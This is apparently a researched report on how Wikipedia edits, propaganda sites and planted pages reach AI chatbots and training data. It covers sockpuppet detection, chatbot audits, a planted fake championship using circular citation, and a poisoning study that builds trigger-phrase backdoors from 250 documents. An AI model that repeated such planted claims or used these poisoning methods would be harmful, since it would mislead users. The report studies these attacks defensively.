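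In January 2026 the journalist Claire Wilmot reported that Portland Communications, a London public-relations firm, had commissioned deceptive Wikipedia edits for its clients for about a decade. Wilmot writes in *To put it simply, it’s hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia* that the firm used undisclosed middlemen, which broke both Wikipedia's terms and the profession's code of conduct. Portland told The Guardian that its policy is to strictly follow every social media platform's rules.

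Wilmot's title is consistent with what the French agency said, since editors tend to reverse outright falsehoods and removals of good sources but are less likely to reverse a change of emphasis. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher quoted in Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026), thinks small edits have a disproportionate effect because readers hardly notice them. Source ratings offer little protection against this, because every sentence in a slanted article can cite a generally reliable newspaper.

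### Links to the Pravda network

Ratings are more useful against citations of the Pravda network, the Russian operation that republishes material from Telegram channels and state media. In March 2025, DFRLab and CheckFirst, a Finnish company that studies disinformation, used Wikipedia's API to search for links to the network's sites. They found 1,907 links to 162 of the sites, on 1,672 pages in 44 language editions. Russian Wikipedia had 922 of the links and Ukrainian Wikipedia had 580, together almost four-fifths of the total. English Wikipedia had 133, French 28 and German 19.

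Editors had been adding the links for years, and added them faster after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Most led to crimea-news.com, the network's first site, and to later portals aimed at Ukraine. The newer "pravda" sites appeared mainly in English and other languages outside the region. Many of the pages were biographies of politicians and soldiers or chronologies of the war.

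DFRLab sees the overlap between biographies in different languages as a sign of coordinated dissemination, and describes the bursts of new links in certain months as strategic. The evidence for this is weak. Translators often copy an article's references from one language edition to another, and editors write more about a war when more is happening in it. The content on Ukrainian Wikipedia also makes a Kremlin campaign less likely, because its articles documented Russian military losses and used words such as "invasion", which Russian propagandists are unlikely to have paid someone to write. Some editors probably found a local news report in a search, didn't recognise the site and cited it.

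The study does not name the accounts that added the links, so it is evidence of contamination but not of a sockpuppet ring. The difference may be small for an AI developer, since an honest editor's citation leads a crawler or a reader to the same page. It matters more for the remedy, because blocking accounts would not remove links that hundreds of unconnected people may have added in good faith, whereas software can list every link to a known domain in seconds. The study reports no clean-up. English Wikipedia could deprecate or blacklist the sites, but most of the links were outside it, and only the Wikimedia Foundation's shared blacklist covers all the language editions.

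### The 2026 midterm accounts

In autumn 2026, a group of accounts rewrote Wikipedia pages about candidates in the United States midterm elections. *Sockpuppets rewrote Wikipedia to present Democratic candidates as socialists* (Mantzarlis, 2026) details the edits to one of these pages. On 21 September, an account called 4hgoat edited the article on Amish Shah, the Democratic candidate in Arizona's 1st congressional district. It deleted text that called him a moderate with a reputation for working across party lines, and added text about his part in a 2019 health care panel organised by the Democratic Socialists of America and his past support for Medicare for All, a proposal for public health insurance. A week later, it added that his opponents had described him as a socialist.

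The new text matched the Republican campaign against Shah, which had circulated video of the same panel. This doesn't show who ran the account, since any committed supporter could have copied the party's themes. An administrator restored the earlier wording on 8 October. The altered text had been on the page in some form for two and a half weeks, during which readers viewed the page about 10,800 times. Anyone who copied Wikipedia for a training corpus during that period would have copied the altered text, and the later correction would not have changed their copy.

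Administrators blocked 4hgoat and 12 other accounts based on both kinds of evidence. Some of the accounts shared devices and locations. Others tried to restore deleted text minutes or hours after administrators had blocked earlier accounts for adding it. In the ten weeks before the vote, nine of the 13 accounts made 163 edits to pages tied to competitive races, mostly to pages about candidates in five Republican-held districts that Democrats hoped to win.

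Editors caught this group before election day, at least on Shah's page, but the operators were careless and were working on pages that many people watch during a campaign. The panel and the health care proposal were real subjects of political debate, so a fact-checker looking only for false statements might have left much of the new text alone. An editor had to compare it with the old version to see what was missing.

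### The accounts nobody has caught

By October 2026, Wikipedia's records identified almost 28,000 sockmasters, according to *How to investigate potential sockpuppets and manipulation on Wikipedia* (Mantzarlis, 2026). This total can't show how common manipulation is or how good editors are at finding it without an estimate of how many accounts escaped detection, which can't be derived from the caught cases. The total would rise if more people cheated or if editors became more watchful.

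The way the big cases came to light gives some reason to think that many others go undetected. Orangemoody's victims complained, and the French editors asked agencies what they were selling. In the Portland case, Wilmot had human sources, and she told Mantzarlis that she had found a "huge body of evidence" in Wikipedia's public records to corroborate them. The records were very useful for confirming the scheme once someone had described it, but by then the edits had continued for about ten years. Editors might have nothing to start from if a patient operator used few accounts and had no angry clients or former colleagues willing to talk.

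Editors could estimate how many coordinated accounts escape detection by thoroughly examining a random sample of accounts. This would take a lot of time, and they would have to rely on behavioural evidence because the CheckUser policy prohibits checking accounts that nobody has reason to suspect.

### Automated detection

Software that compares public text could search more widely without exposing anyone's IP address. Solorio and colleagues tested such a program on 623 cases. It used a standard classifier to compare two editors' comments on discussion pages and predict whether the same person had written them. It reached an F-measure of 73%, a score that combines precision (the share of accusations that are correct) with recall (the share of real sockpuppets that the program finds).

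*Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (Raszewski and De Kock, 2025) uses a much larger dataset, built from 23,610 investigations. The text consists of edit summaries, the short notes in which editors describe a change. For comparison, Raszewski and De Kock added summaries by other people who edited the same articles in the same period, aiming for two of these for every one from a sockpuppet. They removed cases with too little text, which left 13,549, and used 90% of these for training and the other 1,355 for testing.

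The test resembles a real investigation more closely than earlier ones did. For each case, the model learns from the account with the most edits, which is treated as the sockmaster. It then has to distinguish edits by that person's other accounts from edits by bystanders. Earlier researchers had trained on a mixture of the group's accounts, so their models could learn any change of style the person had adopted to avoid detection.

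The difficulty is that one account's summaries offer little to learn from. Raszewski and De Kock's answer is meta-learning, which means training a model so that it can adapt quickly to a new task. Their method, called Reptile, starts with general weights θ. It copies them, trains the copy briefly on one investigation to obtain adapted weights θ′, and then moves the general weights part of the way towards the copy:

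θ ← θ + ε(θ′ − θ)

Here ε is the step size, set at 0.2. After thousands of investigations, the general weights have settled at a point where a little training is enough to adapt them to a new sockmaster.

| Approach | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "not a sockpuppet" | 65.6% | – | – |
| Train on each case from scratch | 68.9% | 59.7% | 69.9% |
| Train first on all earlier cases merged together | 62.8% | 51.5% | 74.8% |
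| Meta-learning | 77.5% | 69.4% | 70.8% |

Meta-learning mainly reduced false accusations, and recall hardly changed. The merged approach did worse than always answering "no". This suggests that sockpuppets share no writing style that a model could learn, at least in edit summaries, and that it is more useful to check whether one account resembles another.

A precision of 69.4% means that about three in ten of the edits the model flagged came from innocent people, in a test where roughly a third of all edits came from sockpuppets. The averages imply that the model wrongly flagged between a sixth and a fifth of the innocent edits, which would be far too many in a search of the whole site. Suppose that only one edit in 100 came from a sockpuppet. Among 10,000 edits, the model would flag about 71 of the 100 sockpuppet edits and, even at the lower error rate, some 1,650 innocent ones. Combining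 many edits from one account should reduce the errors, but Raszewski and De Kock scored only individual edits.

The test may also overstate the model's accuracy. Wikipedia doesn't archive the cases of falsely accused accounts together, so the innocent edits came from bystanders. People whom editors accuse by mistake probably resemble the suspect more than a bystander does, and they are the most important people for a tool to clear. On the other hand, the model had very little information to work with. Almost a quarter of the edits had no summary, so even a perfect reader of summaries would have reached only about 92% accuracy. Raszewski and De Kock suggest adding the text of the edits themselves.

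They conclude that their model can't replace human investigators, though it could provide extra evidence in an open case or prompt someone to look at an account. They also warn that it could expose people who keep a second account for their own safety, for example because they write about politics in a country that imprisons editors. They expect sockmasters to use language models to disguise their style or write their edits for them. That would remove clues such as a missing space after a full stop, but shared targets, timing and votes would still be visible in the public record.

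## Three views on using community ratings in AI systems

Few people have written about whether AI developers should use Wikipedia's source ratings. Many more have argued about whether the ratings are good for Wikipedia, and some of them now cite AI as a reason to care. Renée DiResta, a Georgetown University researcher who studies online manipulation, defends the way editors judge sources. Larry Sanger, who co-founded the site, wants to abolish the perennial sources list. Computer scientists who work on retrieval have mostly not joined that debate, but some are building systems that judge individual claims, which would make a list of publishers less important. None of these people framed the debate as three positions on AI, so grouping them this way takes some interpretation.

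### Open judgment that anyone can contest

In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta asks who should decide which sources count as reliable: volunteers with published guidelines, politicians who think Wikipedia unfairly excludes outlets such as The Epoch Times, or Elon Musk's AI. She prefers the volunteers because their rules are public and anyone who disagrees can use them to argue back. When Musk's Grokipedia launched, its entry on her falsely stated that her team had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. The site has no talk pages, so she sent a correction through a suggestion box and waited about two weeks for the fix. On Wikipedia, she could have shown her evidence to other people and appealed if they rejected it. She grants that debating everything makes Wikipedia slow and vulnerable.

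DiResta also thinks AI explains much of the hostility to Wikipedia. In *The Right-Wing Attack on Wikipedia* (2025), she argues that conservatives want to dethrone the site because developers train AI models on it.

A reference work also needs ongoing correction. DiResta and Ronald Robertson found that Grokipedia's queue of suggested edits froze around 24 April 2026, with more than 13,000 suggestions waiting and no announcement. *Grokipedia's Deafening Silence with Renée DiResta* (Klonick, DiResta and Patja, 2026) discusses why the freeze matters beyond the site's own readers. By one count, other AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times, and they received no signal that it had stopped updating.

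Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's other co-founder, stresses that the site is hard to flood with repeated messages. In *Wikipedia, Ref-Working, and the Battle Over Reality* (DiResta, Wales and Patja, 2025), he says that 10,000 bots repeating a message can overwhelm social media but would fail on Wikipedia, where a hundred strangers who all say the same thing will probably be blocked. He thinks it would be irresponsible not to judge sources, and one thing he considers is how openly a publisher corrects its mistakes.

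Wales also describes a weakness. English speakers are hard to fool about English-language media, and Germans about German media, but he would struggle to tell a good Thai news site from a bad one. A suspicious editor could once spot a fake news site by clicking around, because it had only a few pages, but language models can now fill a whole site.

The Wikimedia Foundation goes further and says AI companies need Wikipedia. In a statement quoted in Techdirt's *Wikipedia Grapples With New Challenges From AI*, it says that when developers leave Wikipedia out, their models' answers become "significantly less accurate, less diverse, and less verifiable". This claim is about Wikipedia's articles, and it could be true even if the source ratings were useless to developers.

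The Foundation's paid data service, Wikimedia Enterprise, sells data closer to the editors' judgments. It sends each article with "credibility signals", such as whether administrators have restricted editing, how experienced the latest editor is and how likely other editors are to revert the latest change. The reasoning is that an edit becomes more trustworthy by surviving later revisions, however trusted its author. In the service's own example, a model estimates a 72% chance that editors will revert an edit whose author described it as simplifying a table cell. The score predicts how other editors will react, not whether the text is false.

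### One group's outlook in every model

Sanger led Wikipedia for its first 14 months and has criticised it for more than a decade. In *Abolish source blacklists*, he argues that editors call the perennial sources list a summary of past discussions but treat it as binding. In his view, the list favours the left. The approved sources include The New York Times, CNN and Mother Jones, while the rejected ones include Breitbart, The Epoch Times, the New York Post and much of Fox News's reporting. A story that only the rejected outlets cover therefore stays out of Wikipedia, or appears as a fringe view, until a mainstream outlet covers it. His examples include Hunter Biden's laptop and the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory.

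He adds that conservatives who cannot cite the sources they trust give up editing political articles, so they are absent from later discussions about sources. If he is right, the ratings could become lopsided even though anyone may take part and no one breaks a rule.

The journalist Ashley Rindsberg also objects to the list's origins. According to his *How Wikipedia Launders Regime Propaganda* (2024), a single pseudonymous editor called MrX created it in 2018, the community never formally adopted it, and its first version rated only The New York Times as generally reliable. MrX also often argued with other editors over the article on Donald Trump. This history may matter less than Rindsberg suggests, since entries have to summarise public discussions and editors had rejected the Daily Mail a year before the list was created. His complaint about the ratings themselves doesn't depend on this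 history. He finds it telling that most conservative American outlets have low ratings while the Chinese state outlets China Daily and Xinhua have the middle one and Qatar's Al Jazeera has the highest.

Critics also want to know who makes these judgments. Sanger reports in *Nine Theses* that only 14.5% of the users with the most authority, including CheckUsers and members of the Arbitration Committee, give their full real names. He thinks they should do so, as people with similar influence at a newspaper would, and that Wikipedia should spend some of its money on protecting them. In the Washington Examiner's *I co-founded Wikipedia, but an anonymous mob runs the show* (2026), he blames a small clique of anonymous administrators for his own ban. Wales answers that authoritarian governments have arrested editors, and that many Russians who write about the war in Ukraine have switched to more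 anonymous accounts. However, this anonymity also keeps readers from finding out whether an editor has a conflict of interest.

Sanger, like DiResta, sees more at stake because of AI. When the interviewer Tucker Carlson suggested that AI greatly expands Wikipedia's power, Sanger agreed, according to a transcript in The Singju Post. He said he had asked chatbots about theology and received some facts that he could find nowhere else online except Wikipedia. The same reasoning applies to ratings. A reader can look elsewhere for a story that one encyclopedia leaves out, but if every major developer filtered its training text with the same list, all their models might lack the same story, and switching chatbots wouldn't reveal the omission.

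Sanger proposes citing far more sources and telling readers who holds each controversial view. He would also allow competing articles, each written within a declared framework, and the perennial sources list could still apply within one of those frameworks. An AI developer could do something similar by labelling sources instead of removing them, or by offering a choice of lists.

DiResta fears that separate source lists would lead people to believe different facts. In the few hours she spent with the AI search engine on Truth Social, Trump's social network, it cited outlets such as Fox News and The Epoch Times and, apart from one reference to Time, no mainstream media. She still got the answer that the 2020 election was not stolen, because the search engine relied on Fox articles acknowledging that it wasn't.

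### Checking claims and filling gaps

A source rating turns into a number easily. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give each type of source a fixed reliability weight, λ(s), and multiply it by the document's similarity to the question:

score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(s)

Suppose a page from a dubious site matches a question closely, with a similarity of 0.9, but its source type has a weight of 0.5. Multiplying the two gives a score of 0.45, so the page ranks below a hospital's page with a similarity of 0.7 and a weight of 0.9, which scores 0.63. In a test on 120 health documents, weighting sources this way raised the share of relevant documents among the top five from 48% to 72%. The test was based on the assumption that the software could recognise weak sources from their metadata, the descriptive information attached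 to each document. A propagandist can try to prevent this by registering a new domain or copying the look of a hospital's site.

Fixed weights also treat everything from a source alike, although good newspapers make mistakes and bad ones are often right. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) describes an alternative modelled on how journalists seek corroboration instead of trusting one authority. The system splits a text into individual claims, gathers evidence on each from several places, and estimates each claim's reliability from how far the evidence agrees or conflicts. This could let it accept corroborated claims from little-known sites and question uncorroborated ones from famous sites.

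Agreement among sources is useful evidence only if the sources are independent. A program that counts pages could wrongly count the more than 150 sites in the Pravda network as independent sources.

Judging single claims may also be harder than judging whole documents. *ReliableRAG* (2026) uses a language model to score the credibility of retrieved material from 0 to 10. With GLM-4-Flash as the judge, the AUC was 0.86 for documents and 0.67 for single facts. AUC is the probability that a credible item scores higher than a false one, so guessing would give 0.5. The system can use other models, and a stronger judge might narrow the gap.

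Neither method helps in a data void. DiResta gives the example of a court decision that the press ignores. Chatbots may have no information about it for some time, and an interested party can publish many press releases and shape what people learn about it. Removing the press releases would leave the chatbot with nothing, or with outdated pages. A better remedy is for someone reliable to quickly publish an accurate account in a form that software can read. DiResta says she now writes partly for language models. Publishing an accurate account first is possible only when someone notices the gap before a propagandist does.

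A strict list can also create gaps. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes a trade-off between coverage and trust. Some of its Icelandic-speaking evaluators objected to answers that cited Wikipedia because anyone can edit it. One evaluator was unsure about a text with many good statistics but no citations, and called it a matter of judgment because an experienced expert had written it.

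### Ratings, procedure and detection

An AI developer could adopt Wikipedia's ratings, the procedure that produces them, or the methods editors use to find coordinated accounts. These are separate choices, and people who reject one may accept another.

The ratings are the easiest part to copy, as Triedman and Mantzarlis did to assess Grokipedia. But some of the people closest to Wikipedia would object to using them as a simple filter. Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025), most of them at the Wikimedia Foundation, stress in *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* that editors often judge a source's reliability for each use. They also distinguish bias from unreliability. A government website may give only the official position and still be the best evidence of what that position is. A developer who deleted every page from a low-rated domain would lose such evidence.

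A developer that borrowed Wikipedia's procedure would hold open discussions, publish the reasons for its decisions and let people reopen them. Maggie Dennis, a vice president at the Wikimedia Foundation, told PEN America in 2024 that Wikipedia's governance would be hard to design from scratch today, and that a copy would need a community willing to give it countless hours. She thought others could more easily adopt Wikipedia's criteria for a reliable source, under which an Associated Press report is a "gold standard" and a Telegram post is almost never acceptable. A developer could keep those criteria and choose different judges. Sanger, who calls Wikipedia's consensus a fiction, wants members of the public from outside the editor community to rate its articles, provided they can prove that they are human and unique. Developers could recruit similar panels to rate publishers.

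Detection means finding out whether several accounts or websites have the same operator. A developer can investigate this without deciding whose politics are right. Detection could also help claim-checking systems count a network of copied sites as one source. Rindsberg, who opposes the ratings, wants more detection than Wikipedia has now. He and Toby Dershowitz report in The Cipher Brief in 2026 that one pseudonymous account wrote more than 40% of the current text of the main article on Al Jazeera's parent network. They suspect a link to Qatar but acknowledge that no public evidence shows one. They propose automatic review when one editor's share of a politically sensitive article passes a threshold such as 40%, and private identity checks for people who make many substantial edits to articles about state-funded media.

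Sanger would relax some of the rules that Rindsberg wants to enforce. He argues that insiders already coordinate outside Wikipedia and that letting everyone do so openly would be healthier. Editors banned him in June 2026 for canvassing, as 404 Media reported in *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for ‘Canvassing’*. Britta Gustafson, the long-time editor, defends the rule against canvassing in Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually*. She writes that outside invitations bring in one side and prevent other editors from seeing who recruited whom.

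### What would settle the disagreement

A developer has little reason to adopt any of these defences if planted text rarely changes what models write. If it changes their output mainly in data voids, publishing better pages might do more good than rating publishers.

Even if the threat is real, ratings may not improve models. A filter that removes propaganda may also remove useful text, and weighting sources by their ratings may help with 120 labelled health documents but do little on the open web.

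DiResta and Sanger disagree most sharply about whether the ratings track accuracy. Wales accepts that many new low-quality outlets are right-wing, and suggests that conservative billionaires should fund better ones. Sanger and Rindsberg attribute the low ratings of right-wing outlets to the editors' politics. To find out who is right, people who did not write the ratings would have to measure how often each publisher is wrong, because counting the approved outlets on each side doesn't measure accuracy.

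It is also unclear whether volunteers can keep up with machines that produce whole websites. Gustafson says less popular articles don't get consistent attention. DiResta gives an example from X, where volunteers write Community Notes that appear only if people with different views agree. During the Los Angeles mayoral primary, a misleading screenshot seemed to show that one candidate had received no votes from a batch of ballots. The volunteers never agreed on a note. Musk's chatbot Grok at first confirmed the claim, then corrected itself after the Associated Press published a fact-check.

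Finally, DiResta and Sanger disagree about what threatens the independence of Wikipedia's source rules. DiResta worries that politicians will pressure Wikipedia into changing them, while Sanger believes that a small group inside Wikipedia already controls them. A developer who relied on the ratings would need some way to detect either problem.

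## Whether planted pages and edits change what models say

Most evidence on whether planted text changes what models write is about retrieval, because anyone can question a chatbot and read its answers and links. Evidence about training is scarcer because developers rarely publish their corpora, and few organisations could afford to train a leading model twice, with and without the suspect pages. Researchers instead look for memorised passages in finished models or train small models themselves.

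### The NewsGuard audit and the data-void study

The most quoted figure comes from Sadeghi and Blachez, who reported for NewsGuard in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false stories 33% of the time. They tested 15 stories, including a claim that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social, which was never available in Ukraine. They asked about each story in three ways: as an "innocent" user who wanted the facts, with a "leading" prompt that assumed the story was true and asked for details, and as a "malign" user trying to generate misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. The chatbots debunked the story in 48% of the 450 answers and neither repeated nor debunked it in 18%.

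The 33% is hard to interpret because it includes answers that repeated a story but urged caution, and the report doesn't separate the results for the three prompt styles. Readers therefore can't tell how often neutral questions got false answers. The false answers also didn't necessarily come from Pravda. Only 56 answers linked to the network's false stories, so at least 95 of the roughly 151 false answers had no such link. Two of the chatbots don't show their sources, so some of those 95 may still have drawn on the network. Others may have come from the state media and Telegram channels that the network copies.

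Seven months later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, reported a much lower figure. The researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, asking each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Five of the questions came from NewsGuard's stories. Three concerned well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. The other five concerned details that only Pravda sites had published, such as a claim that a Russian missile had killed NATO generals in Sumy. Only 21 answers (5%) confirmed a false claim. 34 answers (8%) linked to Pravda sites, and only four of those used the link to support the claim.

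Part of the gap comes from the wording. NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which presupposes the ban, while Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it. The choice of chatbots may matter too. NewsGuard tested six that the later study left out, but it did not publish results for individual chatbots, so nobody can compare the two studies' results for the four they share.

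Differences in scoring explain only part of the gap between NewsGuard's result and that of Alyukov and colleagues, who counted an answer as false only if it confirmed the claim. Of the 30 answers that cited Pravda without endorsing it, ten described conflicting reports and ten called the claim unverified. NewsGuard might have scored many of these as misinformation, but adding all 30 would raise the rate only from 5% to about 12%. Timing may also have lowered the rate, because Alyukov and colleagues ran their test on 22 April 2025, weeks after NewsGuard published its article correcting some of the same stories.

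All 34 links to Pravda appeared in answers to five narrow questions. Answers to the three questions about well-known claims contained none. Copilot supplied 28 of the links and Grok six. Gemini confirmed false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers, but never cited the network. Of the 21 false answers, 17 contained no link to Pravda.

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the links better than grooming does. If the network had groomed the models, they argue, its sites should appear in answers to all sorts of questions, not just obscure ones. This is a good argument against the idea that Pravda has changed how the models generally describe the war. It is a weaker argument that the network has no effect on answers, because a data void produces a false answer only if someone has published something false on the topic. Riddle, an online journal about Russia, considers the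 two sets of findings compatible for a similar reason: false stories thrive on obscure topics until they attract enough attention for someone to rebut them.

Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids, but they doubt that Pravda does, since it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western outlets have covered the subject. That is evidence about the operators' intentions, but an operation that publishes millions of articles will fill some voids even if its operators aren't targeting them.

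### Later audits

Later researchers have reported rates from under 10% to about 70%, mostly because they asked different questions and counted different things.

The largest audit is also among the most reassuring. For their preprint *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) built software that writes questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine. They put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers to questions based on propaganda agreed with Kremlin narratives, and the rate was even lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. When the models did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. No model was best on every measure. Gemini did not cite Kremlin domains, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's view, and ChatGPT rarely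 agreed with it. Greene and Shapiro criticise earlier audits for using few questions and for not explaining how those questions were chosen.

GDI's figures are at the other end of the range because its researchers looked for the worst case, asking only about subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. GDI found that Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a false or contested claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%. These figures include answers that attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and warned that nobody had confirmed it. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 20%. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it and Mistral in 48%, or about a fifth of all Claude's answers and a third of Mistral's.

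The same audit shows that a model's answer to a question can vary by chance. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says it had not. Some answers were an unqualified yes, some attributed the claim to the Russian ministry, and at least one reported finding no evidence for it. An auditor who asks each question only once could therefore get a very different result the next day.

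Demos, a British think tank, tested how five models handled claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an organisation founded by the late mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin and sanctioned by the European Union. According to InternetUA, about one in six of the 3,000 answers supported or amplified the foundation's claims. Another 31% used its narratives without naming the source, and 52% refuted them.

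| Audit | Questions | Answers | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false stories, each with a neutral, a leading and a malign prompt | 450 | Repeating the story, even with a caveat | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 yes-or-no questions, five of them about claims found only on Pravda sites | 416 | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| Demos, as reported by InternetUA | Claims from one sanctioned organisation | 3,000 | Supporting or amplifying the claim | About 17% |
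| GDI | Subjects with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 | Repeating the claim, with or without attribution | About 70% |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 questions from propaganda and ordinary news | Nearly 90,000 | Agreeing with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

These rates can all be right. A chatbot will probably give a sound answer to an ordinary question about the war, but there is a fair chance it will repeat a rumour when asked about one that only Russian sites have covered. None of the audits measures how often real users ask about such rumours. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish aggregate data on what people ask, which would show how often they do.

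However, data voids don't fully explain why AI assistants cite hostile-state sources. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues collected 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 election from four assistants, which cited such sources in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English answers and 4.0% of Latvian answers. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of these citations. Most were to openly Russian state media and institutions, and they appeared most often on well-documented topics. The rate did not rise as the vote approached, so the most likely cause is how the assistants search in Russian, rather than a campaign timed for the election. For Sweden's election the same year, the Russian-language rate was 20.9%.

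Those answers were generally factual, so a citation is a milder problem than a false statement. But the assistants rarely told readers that a source belonged to a state, and readers who follow the link will find whatever else the outlet publishes. The large difference between languages is also not yet settled. In October 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, published an audit of ChatGPT, Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini. According to Riddle, 18% of the answers contained pro-Kremlin narratives or links to pro-Kremlin sources, and the language of the prompt made little difference. The subject mattered more, since ISD found twice as many citations of Russian state-attributed sources in answers about peace talks as in answers about Ukrainian refugees. Biased questions also affected which sources the assistants cited, most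 of all in ChatGPT.

### An invented championship

An audit can show that a chatbot repeated a false claim, but usually not which page caused it, because the claim is on many sites. Ron Stoner avoided this problem by making up a new claim. In a blog post, he describes publishing a press release on a new website that said he was the world champion of 6 Nimmt!, a German card game that, as far as he knows, has no world championship. He also added a paragraph to the game's Wikipedia article, citing that site. When he asked several chatbots who the champion was, they named him.

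The method used circular citation. The Wikipedia paragraph depended entirely on the website, which had no evidence for its story. One man had written both, but a person or program that counts sources would find two that agree and might mistake this for corroboration. Stoner notes that closely matching wording suggests that one source derives from another. A better check is to ask what evidence each source has and whether it would still have that evidence without the other source.

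His edit stayed on Wikipedia from early 2025 until someone removed it within minutes of his publishing the post. Apparently no reader of the quiet article about a card game had seen a reason to check the paragraph, though it was easy to recognise as false once somebody pointed to it.

Stoner did not compare the chatbots' answers before and after the Wikipedia edit, so he can't say how much the edit added to the website's effect. He also picked a question on which no other page disagreed with him, whereas a planted claim about a famous politician would have to compete with thousands of other pages. Stoner expects every leading model trained since his edit to have absorbed his title, but he did not test this, for instance by asking a newer model with web search turned off.

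Propaganda sites may benefit from Wikipedia in the same way. DFRLab, which counted the Pravda links on Wikipedia, also prompted ChatGPT and Gemini and found material from the network in their answers. The answers did not mention the network's ties to Russia, even when their source lists included reports documenting those ties. These results don't show that the chatbots found the sites through Wikipedia, since a search engine could have returned them directly.

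### From a web archive to a model's memory

Planted text must go through more steps to affect a model by way of training. A crawler must collect it, it must pass the developer's filters, and the model must learn enough from it to answer differently.

DFRLab examined the first two steps in April 2026. Its researchers counted Pravda's English-language pages in Common Crawl and found 37 by November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. They also tested whether propaganda from the archive had reached a model, Llama 3.1 405B Base. A base model has not yet had the training that turns it into a chatbot, so it continues any text it receives. The researchers gave the model the opening of a known article and compared its continuation with the original. If a model continues a long passage word for word, that passage or a copy of it was almost certainly in the training data.

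They could not test Pravda this way, because most of its articles are newer than the model. They instead tested an article RT published in January 2023 about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl archived it at least 17 times that year, and the model reproduced it nearly verbatim. The model also reproduced a press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN about a documentary on the Iraq War.

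A test of Doppelgänger, another long-running Russian operation, gave the opposite result. Its site Reliable Russian News had nearly 10,000 pages in Common Crawl from 2023, but the researchers could not get the model to reproduce any of their text. DFRLab takes this as evidence that a page can be in the archive without reaching the model, which is plausible, since Meta filters its data before training. But models memorise mainly repeated text, so Llama may have trained on some of the pages without being able to recite them. Failure to recite a text is therefore only weak evidence that it was missing from the corpus, although a successful recitation is strong evidence that it was included.

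The test also does not show what a model would say when asked about the laboratories. A model that can complete RT's story may be equally able to complete a fact-check of it, and could give either account in its answer. DFRLab argues that such articles can have a disproportionate effect because few non-Russian outlets wrote about the subject. The audit does not test this argument, which extends the idea of data voids to training.

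The share of state-controlled text varies widely between languages. Pravda's English pages are at most about 0.002% of a crawl. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a collection of 118 million state-media articles, finds that state media make up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur, a language spoken mainly in western China. State media publish those pages openly, without having to plant them covertly. A developer who wants a model to learn Uyghur has little other text to use, and deleting the state media would remove up to about a sixth of the Uyghur data.

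### What 250 documents can do

DFRLab and Stoner both cite an experiment that seems to show that even tiny amounts of planted text are dangerous. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch in four sizes, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The aim was to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, so that the model would write normally until the phrase appeared and then produce nonsense.

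They measured success with perplexity, which expresses how badly a model predicts a piece of text. For a text of n tokens (words or parts of words), it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(token | preceding tokens))

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Gibberish has a very high perplexity. The researchers counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The rise exceeded 200 in models of every size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

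The larger models needed no more poisoned documents than the small ones. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, so the same 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly and colleagues found the same dependence on the number of documents when the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and when they poisoned the later training that teaches a chatbot to refuse harmful requests. In the German experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

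None of these experiments tested whether planted documents can change a model's factual claims. DFRLab's summary, that 250 documents can compromise a model's answers, omits that somebody must type the trigger phrase. This matters because no clean document contains that phrase, so the rest of the corpus, however large, doesn't train the model to respond to it differently. A planted claim about Ukrainian laboratories, however, competes with every other document about Ukraine, and a larger corpus contains more of those. The 250-document figure may therefore be a better guide to what an attacker can do with an invented name, such as Stoner's championship, than with a subject that thousands of people have written about.

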